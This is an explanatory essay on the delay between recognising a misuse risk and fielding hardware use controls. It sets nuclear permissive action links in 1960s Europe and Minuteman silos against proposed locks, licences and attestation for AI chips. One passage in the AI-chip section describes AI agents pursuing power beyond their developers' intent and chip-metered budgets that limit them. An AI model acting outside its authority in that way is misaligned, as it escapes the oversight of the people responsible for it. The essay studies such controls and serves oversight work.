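# How long hardware use controls take to follow recognised misuse risks, from nuclear weapons to AI chips and model weights

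## What a hardware use control is and how its delay is measured

A hardware use control is a mechanism in a device, or attached to it, that blocks or limits unauthorised use of the device. The classic example is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the correct code. Similar controls are common in commercial products. On an iPhone, for example, mechanisms on the chip stop people from installing unauthorised applications. In the past few years, researchers and some US lawmakers have proposed similar controls for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, so that a smuggled or misused chip would stop working.

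A control of this kind can arrive long after the device does, and every unit sold in the meantime lacks it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that developing and deploying such controls for AI chips could take months with luck, but more probably years. It also warned that the need for them could become acute within several years. The timing could therefore be tight, and whether the controls would arrive in time depends on how the delay is measured.

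### Rules, guards, reports and locks

An immobiliser, which keeps a car's engine from starting without the matching key, is a hardware use control. The law that only licensed drivers may drive is a rule. It works on people who obey it or fear the penalty, but it does not stop the engine from starting for anyone else. A car-park attendant who hands keys only to owners is a guard. A tracker that sends the car's position to the owner's phone is a reporting mechanism, which reveals where or how a device is in use but cannot stop it working, so a thief can still drive the car away.

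Control of AI chips has so far depended mostly on rules. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, says that by the summer of 2025 it had put Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer suspected of passing chips to China, on a list of firms it would not deal with. Shipping records show more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips going to Megaspeed within the next eight months, according to a New York Times examination carried in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. A block list cannot stop anyone from using a chip that has already shipped. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the same gap as the reason for Washington's blanket ban on advanced chip exports to China, since no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorised person from using an exported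 chip.

Nuclear forces use all of these methods together. The two-person rule, as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes it, requires at least two cleared people whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to spot a wrong step by the other. Despite its name, the rule is a form of guard, while the PAL is a hardware use control. American officials group both under the wider term "use control", which the Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines as "systems, devices, or procedures" that allow timely authorised use while precluding or delaying unauthorised detonation. Two parts of that definition also apply to other devices. A control must let the rightful user through promptly, and a lock works if it delays a thief long enough for the owner to respond.

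The distinction between reporting and blocking matters most in current American legislation, where the two are easily confused. In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was preparing a bill to track chips after sale and prevent those without a proper licence from booting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors and which reached Congress in May 2025, pursues only the first aim. It would show where chips are without disabling diverted ones, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), and Foster plans a separate licensing bill for 2027. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the chip security text that the Michigan congressman offered in June 2026, is a mandate for reporting mechanisms under the definitions above. It accepts on-site audits, periodic attestations by a trusted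 company or location signals from the chip, and it states that nothing in it directs the government to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The same parts can be used to verify how a chip is used or to control its use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure holding an AI chip and a second processor that checks how the chip is being used. The second processor can be configured only to verify the owner's claims, or to run software that enforces rules on the chip. Whether a device counts as a use control therefore depends on what it is configured to do, not on which components it contains. Writers on AI policy often use the looser phrase "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which covers both functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends the phrase to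 solutions that need no new hardware, only a software update that uses security features already in the chip.

### Chips, weights and signed statements

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for training or running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands or more of these chips into one cluster. A control on them would leave nearly all other chips unaffected. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

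Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on suitable hardware. Most proposals start with the accelerator chip because, unlike the file, it is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time.

Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that controls its hardware. The manufacturer can often update it after sale, so a firmware update is the quickest way to add a control to a device already in use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) relies on such an update to add an operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip stops or slows down.

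Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave it, and anyone may know the matching public key. A security module on the chip records, for example, which firmware is loaded, signs the record with the private key and sends it to a recipient, who checks the signature against the public key. If it matches, the record came from that chip and nobody altered it on the way. However, someone who extracts the private key can make a different chip pass as the first. Location verification builds on attestation by timing the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip came from at most about 1,500 kilometres away.

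A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data secret from the machine's operator. A developer could run its model inside one on a rented server without the server's owner being able to read the weights. CNAS stresses that the designers of commercial versions did not generally expect a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Devices exposed to physical attack can be made tamper-evident, which means they show that someone has interfered with them, like the seal on a medicine bottle. They can also be made tamper-resistant, which means they make interference hard or destroy what they protect. Some American nuclear weapons, for example, carry a system that detects an intruder and destroys critical components without human involvement.

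### Three different risks

The first risk is that a thief or smuggler holds the device. With exported goods, this usually happens through diversion, which means moving an item to a user or country not approved to receive it. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The chips first went into a data centre in Malaysia, where inspectors could see them, and then to China. Location verification could have exposed the move, and an operating licence could have left the chips useless once the regulator declined to renew it.

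In other cases the device is where it should be, but its authorised holder misuses it. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and wired them together for AI training, in breach of the company's terms. A more serious case would be a developer training a model it had agreed not to train. A lock can't prevent this kind of misuse if the holder also has the key, so someone else must keep it. American missile crews, for instance, need a launch code transmitted from outside before they can fire.

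The remaining risk is that an AI system running on the chip acts outside its authority without any person misusing it. O'Gara and colleagues list loss of control over AI systems separately from misuse, and include under it agents that pursue power in ways their developers never intended. Checks on possession do not catch this, because the chip is in the right building, its owner is entitled to it and its licence is valid. Hardware can still limit how much the system does before someone has to renew the licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a preprint on governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), describes a signed licence with an expiry date and a budget, which the chip enforces without contacting a network. The budget has to be in something a chip can meter, such as arithmetic operations, running time or the number of times the agent calls a tool. The chip cannot determine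 whether the agent did any harm within that budget, so people or institutions off the chip must judge that.

Each risk needs its own dates. A control that a government ordered against smugglers may do nothing about an errant AI system, and counting it as a response to both risks would make the response to errant AI systems look faster than it was.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The recognition date is the first documented date on which someone able to act on the risk described it as needing a remedy. The decision lag runs from that date to a binding decision to install a control. The fielding lag runs from that decision to the first controlled unit in ordinary use, so prototypes and trials do not count. The coverage lag runs from that first unit until nine-tenths of the relevant stock has the control. Many lags would never end if the threshold were full coverage, because a few old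 units remain in storage. Activation is when someone switches on the installed control and enforces it.

An invented example is a portable laser cutter strong enough to open safes. Its installed base, the units in use at a given time, is 10,000. Owners replace 1,000 a year, oldest first, and nobody can fit a lock to an old one.

| Event | Year | Stage that ends |
|---|---|---|
| The interior ministry writes that stolen cutters call for a remedy | 0 | (recognition date) |
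| Parliament orders a keypad lock in every new cutter | 2 | Decision lag: 2 years |
| The first customer receives a cutter with a lock | 4 | Fielding lag: 2 years |
| 9,000 of the 10,000 cutters have locks | 13 | Coverage lag: 9 years |
| The ministry has the locks switched on, once repair shops have the codes | 15 | (activation) |

The minister can truthfully say that the state responded in two years, but an engineer would probably say four, and a burglar would have noticed no difference for fifteen. All three answers are accurate. The longest stage took nine years because 9,000 cutters had to be replaced at 1,000 a year, not because the keypad was hard to design. If the old cutters could have accepted the lock as a firmware update, that stage might have taken months.

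A manufacturer can activate a lock from the first unit sold or leave it dormant for years. CNAS proposes dormancy for AI chips, arguing that once the government has mandated the features, they "need not be used immediately" and would be ready when a threat appeared. This would allow a fast response later, but until the controls are activated, a count of installed controls would overstate how much protection exists.

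Published estimates for AI chips differ partly because they cover different stages. CNAS gives 18 months to four years for the engineering. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats that range and adds four years for sufficiently wide deployment, for a total of five and a half to eight years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests one to two years to develop a separate security device mounted beside the chip, then a year for mass production and retrofitting. The 2024 firmware proposal gives one year for existing chips, provided they already have certain security features. All four estimates start when engineers begin work, so none includes the decision lag.

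The decision lag for a hardware use control on AI chips has not ended. In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act gained the last approval it needed from congressional leaders to go into the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had yet to pass the bill. Passage would commit the government to reporting mechanisms, not to a use control, so the lag would continue.

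What counts as the "relevant stock" also depends on the risk. Huizenga's text excludes chips inside the United States, which may be reasonable if the risk is smuggling, since the chips of concern are abroad. If the risk is an AI system exceeding its authority, the relevant stock also includes chips in American data centres, and an export control could cover every exported chip while leaving most of the problem unaddressed.

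### Choosing the recognition date

The length of a measured delay depends on the starting date, and researchers can nearly always find an earlier one. The starting date must therefore come from a dated document that treats the risk as something that needs a remedy, and whose author is able to act. Being able to act means having the power to order, fund or build the control, or a vote in a body that has that power, so ministers, commanders, manufacturers and legislators qualify. Evidence that officials knew of an incident is not enough. For example, when a US Commerce Department official and Singaporean police questioned Megaspeed's chair in June 2025, they were investigating a suspected offence, and the questioning by itself did not amount to a proposal to change the chips.

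A request for comment that the Commerce Department issued in October 2023 does meet the conditions. As quoted by CNAS, the department sought "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large AI models with capabilities of concern, and it offered to exempt chips with such features from some export controls. The recognition date for the risk that a chip's holder will use it in a forbidden way is therefore October 2023 at the latest. In this and every other case, especially secret ones, an older document could turn up and move the recognition date earlier, so a measured decision lag is a minimum.

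Warnings by outsiders go in a separate column. Suppose a trade magazine had described the safe-cracking danger of the laser cutter six years before the ministry did. Counting from the article would lengthen the delay from fifteen years to twenty-one, although during those six years nobody who had read it had the power to require a lock. The time from an outsider's warning to official recognition shows how long a concern takes to reach people with power, while the lags after recognition show how long those people take to act, and the two can have different causes. Combining them would also distort comparisons between technologies, since one that academics debate in public attracts many early warnings, while a secret weapon attracts few because outsiders don't know enough to worry. The warnings still need to be recorded, because otherwise an institution could make its delay look shorter by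 ignoring its critics for longer.

Because the rule depends on documents, it will sometimes date recognition later than the knowledge behind it, since people able to act sometimes have reasons to write nothing down. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, at a time when, The Business Times reports, US authorities were charging Nvidia customers with diverting them. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track chips but "never put anything in writing", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The error is limited because the earliest document from any party able to act sets the date, so a manufacturer's silence cannot postpone it once a regulator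 has put the problem on record.

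## Nuclear weapons in Europe: from the first warnings to coded locks

The United States developed the permissive action link, a coded lock, to address a problem it had created by stationing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe during the 1950s. By the summer of 1960, some allied aircraft and missiles stood ready with complete American weapons on board. American officials ordered locks about sixteen months after a written warning. Fitting them took longer, and the declassified papers give much clearer dates for the warning and the order than for the installation.

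### Allied aircraft, American custody

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), held all American nuclear weapons. The armed services wanted custody and won it in stages, which the Pentagon's own *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978) describes. President Truman first released nuclear components to the military in 1951, for storage on Guam, and in 1959 President Eisenhower gave the Defense Department custody of every weapon at a military site. For most of those years, the argument was about which Americans should hold the weapons.

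In December 1957, after the Soviet Union had launched its first satellites, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered NATO a stock of nuclear warheads in Europe. The warheads would stay in American custody until war came, and then go to the allied commander. Host governments raised few objections to storing the weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, the West German and Italian governments raised none in the 1950s and did not even ask when or how the weapons might be used.

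American law was the harder obstacle, because it forbade any foreign government to possess an American nuclear weapon. Whether the arrangement was legal therefore depended on what "custody" meant. NATO's military headquarters took it to mean enough American control that an outsider would have to use force to get at a weapon, though nobody specified how much force. When Congress loosened the law in 1958 to allow closer cooperation with allies, Pentagon witnesses gave the more concrete assurance that the nuclear components would be kept separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them.

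Keeping the parts of weapons separate guarded against unauthorised use, since a pilot couldn't drop a bomb whose core was in an American storeroom, but it also delayed their use. The Pentagon's policy was to hold back at least one essential component unless doing so would badly harm readiness. It exempted the Thor and Jupiter missiles because taking a part out of an assembled missile would slow the launch too much. For those missiles, an allied officer and an American custodian each held a key to the launch panel instead. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander ordered allied strike forces onto quick reaction alert, with complete weapons already loaded on aircraft and missiles. Once the order took effect that July, American control of a bomb under an allied aircraft depended on the American standing next to it.

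### The inspection of late 1960

The objections came from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose nine senators and nine representatives oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress. Its members had defended the 1958 law in reliance on the Pentagon's assurance. In February 1960 Chet Holifield, a congressman on the committee, complained on the floor of the House about an "erosion of civilian control" and about plans to share weapons with allies. That year the committee also asked two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into what its members later called the permissive link. Holifield recalled this request when the committee questioned General Lyman Lemnitzer about the device.

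In November and December 1960 Holifield and four colleagues inspected fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Their report was largely about the law. They found "serious doubt" that the limited American hold on weapons in alert positions met the legal ban on foreign possession, and they accused the Defense Department of failing to keep Congress informed. Their practical recommendations ranged from shielding weapons against rifle fire to improving NATO's communications, and included installing a permissive action link on every weapon in NATO Europe.

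Holifield sent the summary to President Kennedy on 15 February 1961, less than four weeks after the inauguration. In his covering letter, he reported that all five inspectors endorsed the study. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) issued the letter before it had formally organised for the new Congress. The document is dated, was written by people with a vote on the matter, and includes a specific remedy, so it meets every condition for a recognition date.

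One account has Kennedy recognising the danger only in late 1961, months after he received Holifield's warning and after he had already acted on it. According to *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a newspaper report from November 1965, an AEC representative asked him at a White House meeting, "do you realise that a Belgian pilot could start World War III?" The report relied on unnamed atomic energy officials, four years after the event. If the exchange took place, it may have given Kennedy detail that he lacked.

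### Holding back the weapons

Kennedy's first response was to stop sending more weapons to allied forces. Four days before leaving office, Eisenhower had signed an order dispersing a new batch of weapons. On 7 February 1961 the AEC's acting chairman told Kennedy that the commission would delay the order so he could review it. A policy directive in April called for quickly securing the weapons already in Europe against unauthorised use. On 20 May Kennedy allowed the deliveries to American forces but withheld further weapons for allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, he and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, maintained that halt until plans for installing the locks were under way.

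The halt gave them a bargaining position. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, wanted allied deliveries to resume because he thought that withholding warheads from forces trained to use them would damage the alliance. In March 1962 he sent Kennedy a memorandum asking him to release the weapons and assuring him that the Pentagon was developing a permissive action link "on an urgent priority". Kennedy agreed. On 10 April 1962, nearly eleven months after he had decided to withhold the weapons, National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 143 allowed the deliveries to resume and directed the AEC to develop and produce the locks as soon as practicable.

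Other officials had meanwhile been reaching similar views. The Department of State's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) shows that one of the department's legal advisers supported a defence memorandum on tightening custody. The Partridge task force, named after its head, judged the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but wanted more protection against the seizure of those assigned to allied forces. It thought permissive links would help, according to archival commentary reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*.

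The halt never applied to weapons for American units, and the number of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe rose by 60 per cent between 1961 and the end of 1963. Each new weapon that arrived without a lock added to the number that technicians would have to convert later.

### Locks already in the laboratory

Engineers had working hardware before any president asked for it. Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons engineering laboratory in New Mexico, dates its development of the PAL to 1960. doc.surf's *Permissive action link*, an unsigned encyclopedia article, reports that some European weapons had trial mechanisms as early as 1959, though it is weak evidence for so specific a claim. It also reports that the device was first called a "proscribed action link", and that military leaders changed the word to "permissive" because "proscribed" means forbidden.

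Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* notes that the Joint Committee took credit for the idea, but that there is evidence that Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought of it in 1957 or 1958 without pressing it on the government. Iklé could advise the armed forces but could not order or build a lock, so his work counts as an outside warning. The laboratories are harder to classify because they could build one. Finding a Sandia paper dated 1960 that described unauthorised use as a problem to be fixed would move the recognition date back by up to about a year.

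In 1962 General Maxwell Taylor, then Kennedy's military adviser, visited the laboratories and described what he saw in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962). He found two teams with different ideas of what the device should do. Sandia had a simple combination lock, intended mainly for the Jupiter missiles, which it expected to have ready for installation "next fall". The lock would not stop tampering or sabotage, and someone able to take the warhead apart could bypass it in two to four hours.

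The laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to guard against many more threats: an ally seizing a weapon, a psychotic person trying to fire one, a saboteur trying to set one off or disable it, and a thief stealing one. Its system needed several more years of work and a special communications network to deliver the codes in time. It could go only into new weapons, so Sandia's lock was the only one of the two that could secure the weapons already in Europe.

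Taylor also noticed that the scientists were working on their own initiative and had set their own objectives. After eighteen months of committee reports and policy reviews, officials had still not decided how well the locks had to perform, how soon the government needed them, which weapons to protect or who would hold the codes.

### How the lock worked

In early PALs, according to *Cold War Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014), a combination lock joined to a small electric motor operated the weapon's arming switch. While the lock was closed, it isolated the electronics from the explosive charge that starts the nuclear reaction. To open it, an operator connected a control box to the weapon by cable and entered a code. The link is called "permissive" because the correct code only allowed the arming switch to move, and the crew still had to arm the weapon and launch or drop it in the normal way.

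Many weapons had no room for this mechanism or could not easily be retrofitted with it. For these, the AEC proposed a simpler arrangement based on the arming plug, which had to be inserted into a socket for the weapon to work. A mechanical combination lock would cover the socket, and safes that destroyed their contents if someone broke in would hold the plugs. A thief would therefore need both the plug and the combination.

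Later versions changed how crews entered the code and how many codes a weapon accepted:

| Type | Example of use | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Artillery shells, Nike Hercules and Honest John missiles | One five-digit combination, dialled by hand |
| Category A | Pershing missile | One four-digit code, electromechanical switch |
| Category B | Several types of aircraft bomb | One four-digit code, entered through a controller in the cockpit |
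| Category D | Lance missile, later bombs and shells | Any of six six-digit codes |

The chance of unlocking a weapon with a single guess fell from one in 10,000 with a four-digit code to about one in 167,000 with six valid codes among a million. The designers also meant the multiple codes to let commanders unlock weapons selectively, whereas a weapon with a single code can be released in only one way.

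A PAL is different from the parts that prevent accidents. Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference on weapon design, describes "weak links", components that fail early under heat or shock and disable the weapon before a fire or crash can set it off. Weak links would not stop a determined crew from using an undamaged weapon.

### Wiesner's five options

By the spring of 1962 Kennedy had ordered locks for weapons assigned to allies, but he had not decided how far the programme should go. He asked Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, what the options would cost and how fast they could be completed, and Wiesner replied on 29 May. Kennedy responded eight days later, on 6 June, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), usually known as NSAM 160, which had Wiesner's memorandum attached.

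Wiesner began by listing four possible objectives for a lock, in what he considered rising order of technical difficulty. A lock could keep a weapon from a single psychotic individual. It could satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control. It could prevent unauthorised use by American or allied military forces during high tension or actual combat. Or it could keep a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force.

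He took the best equipment available and asked how much it would advance each objective, rather than designing for one of them. Existing precautions already gave some protection against a disturbed individual, and he thought the lock would make that protection "probably decisive". He also thought it would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by troops in a crisis. He left the legal question to others. He promised little against seizure, because captors with enough time could work around the lock, and only a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with would fully defeat them. Taylor's figure of two to four hours supports this view, since that is long enough to frustrate a lone officer in a panic but much less useful against a government that has taken over an airbase.

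The five programmes differed in which weapons they covered:

| Alternative | Weapons to be fitted with locks | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including the British ones | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
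| IV | The above plus American weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | The above plus American weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth and largest option, which cost eight times as much as the first and would take fourteen months longer. The first would have covered the weapons that most worried Congress, those on alert with allied crews. By choosing the fifth, Kennedy accepted that American troops could also use the weapons without authorisation, a risk that NSAM 143 had addressed only in general terms.

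Money was not much of an obstacle. The two largest programmes each required $10.7 million in the first budget year, so the extra carriers and British bases did not raise the immediate cost. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later gave figures for the European stock that imply about 3,850 weapons in January 1961, which puts the full programme at very roughly $6,000 a weapon. Wiesner concluded that it was technically possible to equip everything quickly at "relatively small cost", and that the choice was now purely one of policy.

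Wiesner stated that his plan left out the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile too small to take a lock. It was made for infantry units near the front line, where losing control of a weapon was most likely. It reached American troops in Europe in 1962 and stayed in West Germany until 1967. Wiesner also wanted an improved electronic lock built into all future weapons, so that later presidents would have the option of using it. When Kennedy ordered the existing locks, he also ordered urgent research into more advanced devices.

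### Would a locked weapon fire?

Nuclear planners describe their central difficulty as making a weapon that will "always" work when the president orders its use, or it deters nobody, and "never" work otherwise. Any lock helps prevent unauthorised use but adds some risk that the weapon will fail when ordered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough given their purpose.

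They worried that the mechanism might jam, especially since the plan called for installing hardware that had only just left development. They also worried that, even if the mechanism worked, the code might not arrive because an attack had cut the telephone lines or killed the people who held the code. Either failure would leave a NATO squadron under attack with bombs it could not use.

Wiesner had an answer to each. He wrote that the equipment and its installation method were so simple that people by then generally agreed the mechanism would not reduce reliability. The declassified text gives no failure rate or test result to support this opinion, and a sceptical general could reasonably have asked for one.

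His answer on the codes was stronger. A crew was already forbidden to fire without an order, so the combination could be sent by the same route as the order. If no order could get through, a crew had no authority to fire even an unlocked weapon. The lock therefore added a new way to fail only where an order might get through but the code might not, and that risk depended on how complicated the commanders made their coding procedures.

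He also answered the objection about readiness by suggesting that, in an emergency, a headquarters could give the combination to the American custodian in the field. The unit would then be as ready to fire as it had been before the lock was fitted, but part of the lock's benefit would be lost because control would also return to what it had been. This reply made the programme acceptable because it postponed the main decision about how far down the chain of command to keep the codes.

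Officials were still working on that question two years later. In November 1963, Kennedy (1963) asked the Pentagon and the AEC for a summary of their procedures for permissive link devices. Howard (1964), in *Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee by William J. Howard*, described managing the codes with two teams, which applies the logic of the two-person rule to the codes instead of the weapon. A lock protects a weapon only if its code is kept secure, so the Europeans and Americans who handled the weapons still needed guarding after the locks were installed.

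### From the order to the airfields

Installation went more slowly than Wiesner had projected in his table. On 22 March 1963, nine months after the order, the White House gave the work the top priority rating for government programmes, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Governments seldom do this for a project that is comfortably on schedule, although the aim may have been to prevent delays rather than to fix one. In August the Pentagon postponed a decision on whether to install the links on Minuteman missiles in the United States as well until it had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

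Wiesner's date for finishing the whole European programme was August 1964. On 22 July 1964 the deputy secretary of defence sent Bundy revised installation schedules, which listed requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966 (Department of Defense, *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense*, 1964). Some of the later entries may have been for weapons not yet delivered, but the programme was plainly not going to finish that August.

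It had still not ended the next summer. NSAM 334, of 1 June 1965, directed that weapons for both allied and American forces in continental Europe should have PALs "at the earliest practicable date", starting with weapons on quick reaction alert. This was almost the wording of April 1962. The priority given to alert weapons, which had started the argument in 1960, suggests that some of them still had no lock five years later. The memorandum was also narrower than the programme Kennedy had chosen, which had included weapons in Britain and on carriers.

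Progress was slow partly because the stock kept growing while technicians were fitting the locks. McNamara told NATO ministers in May 1965 that there were more than 5,900 American nuclear weapons in Western Europe and that about 1,800 more were planned within a year, which would bring the total to twice the January 1961 level. Fitting nine-tenths of the January 1961 stock would have required about 3,500 locks, but the same share of the stock planned for mid-1966 required about 6,900. This growth made the target harder to reach, even though factories could fit locks to some new weapons before delivery.

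### How long it took

None of these papers records when the first locked weapon entered ordinary service in Europe. It could have been as early as autumn 1962, as little as three months after the order, if Sandia's lock for the Jupiters arrived on time. Howard's account of code handling makes it likely that locked weapons were in service by December 1964. The fielding lag was therefore plausibly between three months and two and a half years. It could have been as short as three months because Sandia had done most of the engineering before the decision.

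The end of the coverage lag is equally uncertain. NSAM 334 shows that some weapons lacked PALs in June 1965, but nine-tenths might already have had them. If the last schedule held, the work finished by the end of 1966. The answer also depends on what counts as a lock. Artillery shells and air defence weapons made up about a third of McNamara's 5,900, and Wiesner's plan had only mechanical combination locks for the main types among them, the 8-inch shell and the Nike Hercules. Coverage of nine-tenths by 1966 is believable if those locks count, but the original programme could never have reached that level if only coded electromechanical switches count.

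| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lag | 15 February 1961 | 6 June 1962 | 16 months |
| Fielding lag | 6 June 1962 | Between autumn 1962 and December 1964 | 3 to 30 months |
| Coverage lag | First locked weapon | Possibly by June 1965, probably by the end of 1966 | Between 6 months and a little over 4 years |

The decision lag is the only firm number in the table, though it depends slightly on what counts as the decision. NSAM 143 was already a binding order to produce locks for weapons assigned to allied forces, and if it counts as the decision for those weapons, the lag was 14 months. The whole process, from the recognition date to the end of 1966, took just under six years.

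The decision lag depends heavily on the starting point. Holifield's speech of February 1960 described a custody problem and demanded that the government face it, but did not mention locks or dwell on unauthorised firing. The lag is 28 months if the speech counts as recognition of the risk, and about eleven years if the count starts in 1951, when the military first received nuclear components.

| Starting point | Years to the order of June 1962 | Years to the end of 1966 | Share spent deciding |
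|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee's report, February 1961 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 22% |
| Holifield's speech, February 1960 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 34% |
| First nuclear components to the military, 1951 | About 11 | About 15.5 | About 70% |

The choice of starting date changes the explanation for the delay as well as its length. If we count from 1961, the government decided quickly and spent most of the time installing the locks. If we count from 1951, it spent most of the time failing to decide, and installation seems quick by comparison. Someone trying to shorten such delays would therefore focus on manufacturing in the first case and on political decisions in the second.

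The 1961 date is better for the risk of allied use, because that risk did not yet exist in 1951. The components transferred that year went to American forces on an American island, separate from the rest of the weapon, and no ally had a loaded American bomb until years later. The case for 1961 is weaker for the risk that American officers would use a weapon without orders, which became possible as soon as the military held complete weapons. The AEC fought hard in the 1940s to keep the stock out of military hands, but its recorded arguments were about civilian authority and technical skill, and its remedy was to have civilians hold the weapons. If a document from those years is found in which an official worried about a rogue American crew and asked for a device to stop it, the longer figure will be right for that risk.

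## Weapons where controls came decades later or not at all

Kennedy's 1962 order required locks on weapons in or near Europe. It left out the intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers and missile submarines, which only Americans handled. No ally could seize one of these weapons, so the main remaining risk was that an American crew would fire without an order. Engineers already had a working lock, so the difficulty of inventing one can't explain much of the delay that followed. Missile crews in the United States worked without a real lock until 1977, American submarine crews did until 1997, and British submarine crews still do.

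### Minuteman missiles

The Minuteman is an intercontinental missile kept ready in an underground silo. The first entered service during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the force grew to 1,000. Officials with the power to order locks for the missiles were considering them by August 1963 at the latest, when the Department of Defense memorandum deferred a decision. The memorandum dates recognition of the risk less firmly than Holifield's report does for the European weapons, because officials can study a device without accepting that they need it.

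Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, believed that the locks had been installed. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later became a scholar of nuclear command, asked him about them in January 2004. McNamara replied that he had personally overseen their installation and considered them essential. Blair then told him that everyone on the crews had known the combination. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and demanded to know who had authorised it, according to Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004).

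According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range missiles and bombers, had quietly set the locks to eight zeros. Crews working through the launch checklist had to confirm that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. SAC was more worried that a lock might delay an authorised launch than that someone might launch without authorisation.

After press reports in 2013 revived the claim that the Minuteman launch code had been eight zeros, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The Air Force answered that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) went through the old launch manuals in a reply to that denial.

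The panel had eight small wheels, each showing one digit. The June 1973 manual gives their setting "under normal conditions" as 00000000. To prepare the missiles for launch, a crew member turned a switch on the panel, which passed the code to a second panel and unlocked the missiles. The crew could then turn their launch keys. Turning the switch was step five of the checklist, and no earlier step required the crew to dial in a code. In the March 1978 manual, the crew had to insert an unlock code before turning the switch.

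The normal setting does not prove much by itself, because the zeros could have been a resting position, like a padlock left at 0000 when that isn't its combination. Blair's case depends on the missing checklist step and on his memory, which he says thousands of former crew members share, that the wheels also stayed at zero during the firing procedure.

SAC's own history for 1977, which Blair quotes, is better evidence. It describes a programme called Rivet Save, which removed the enabling code from the launch control centres and fitted a new panel that worked only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order. The removal implies that the code had been in the control centres before. The passage does not give the digits, so the Air Force's denial may be correct in some narrow sense, for example if the true code was stored inside the panel. The code's location matters more than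 its digits, because a code does not restrain a crew that already holds it.

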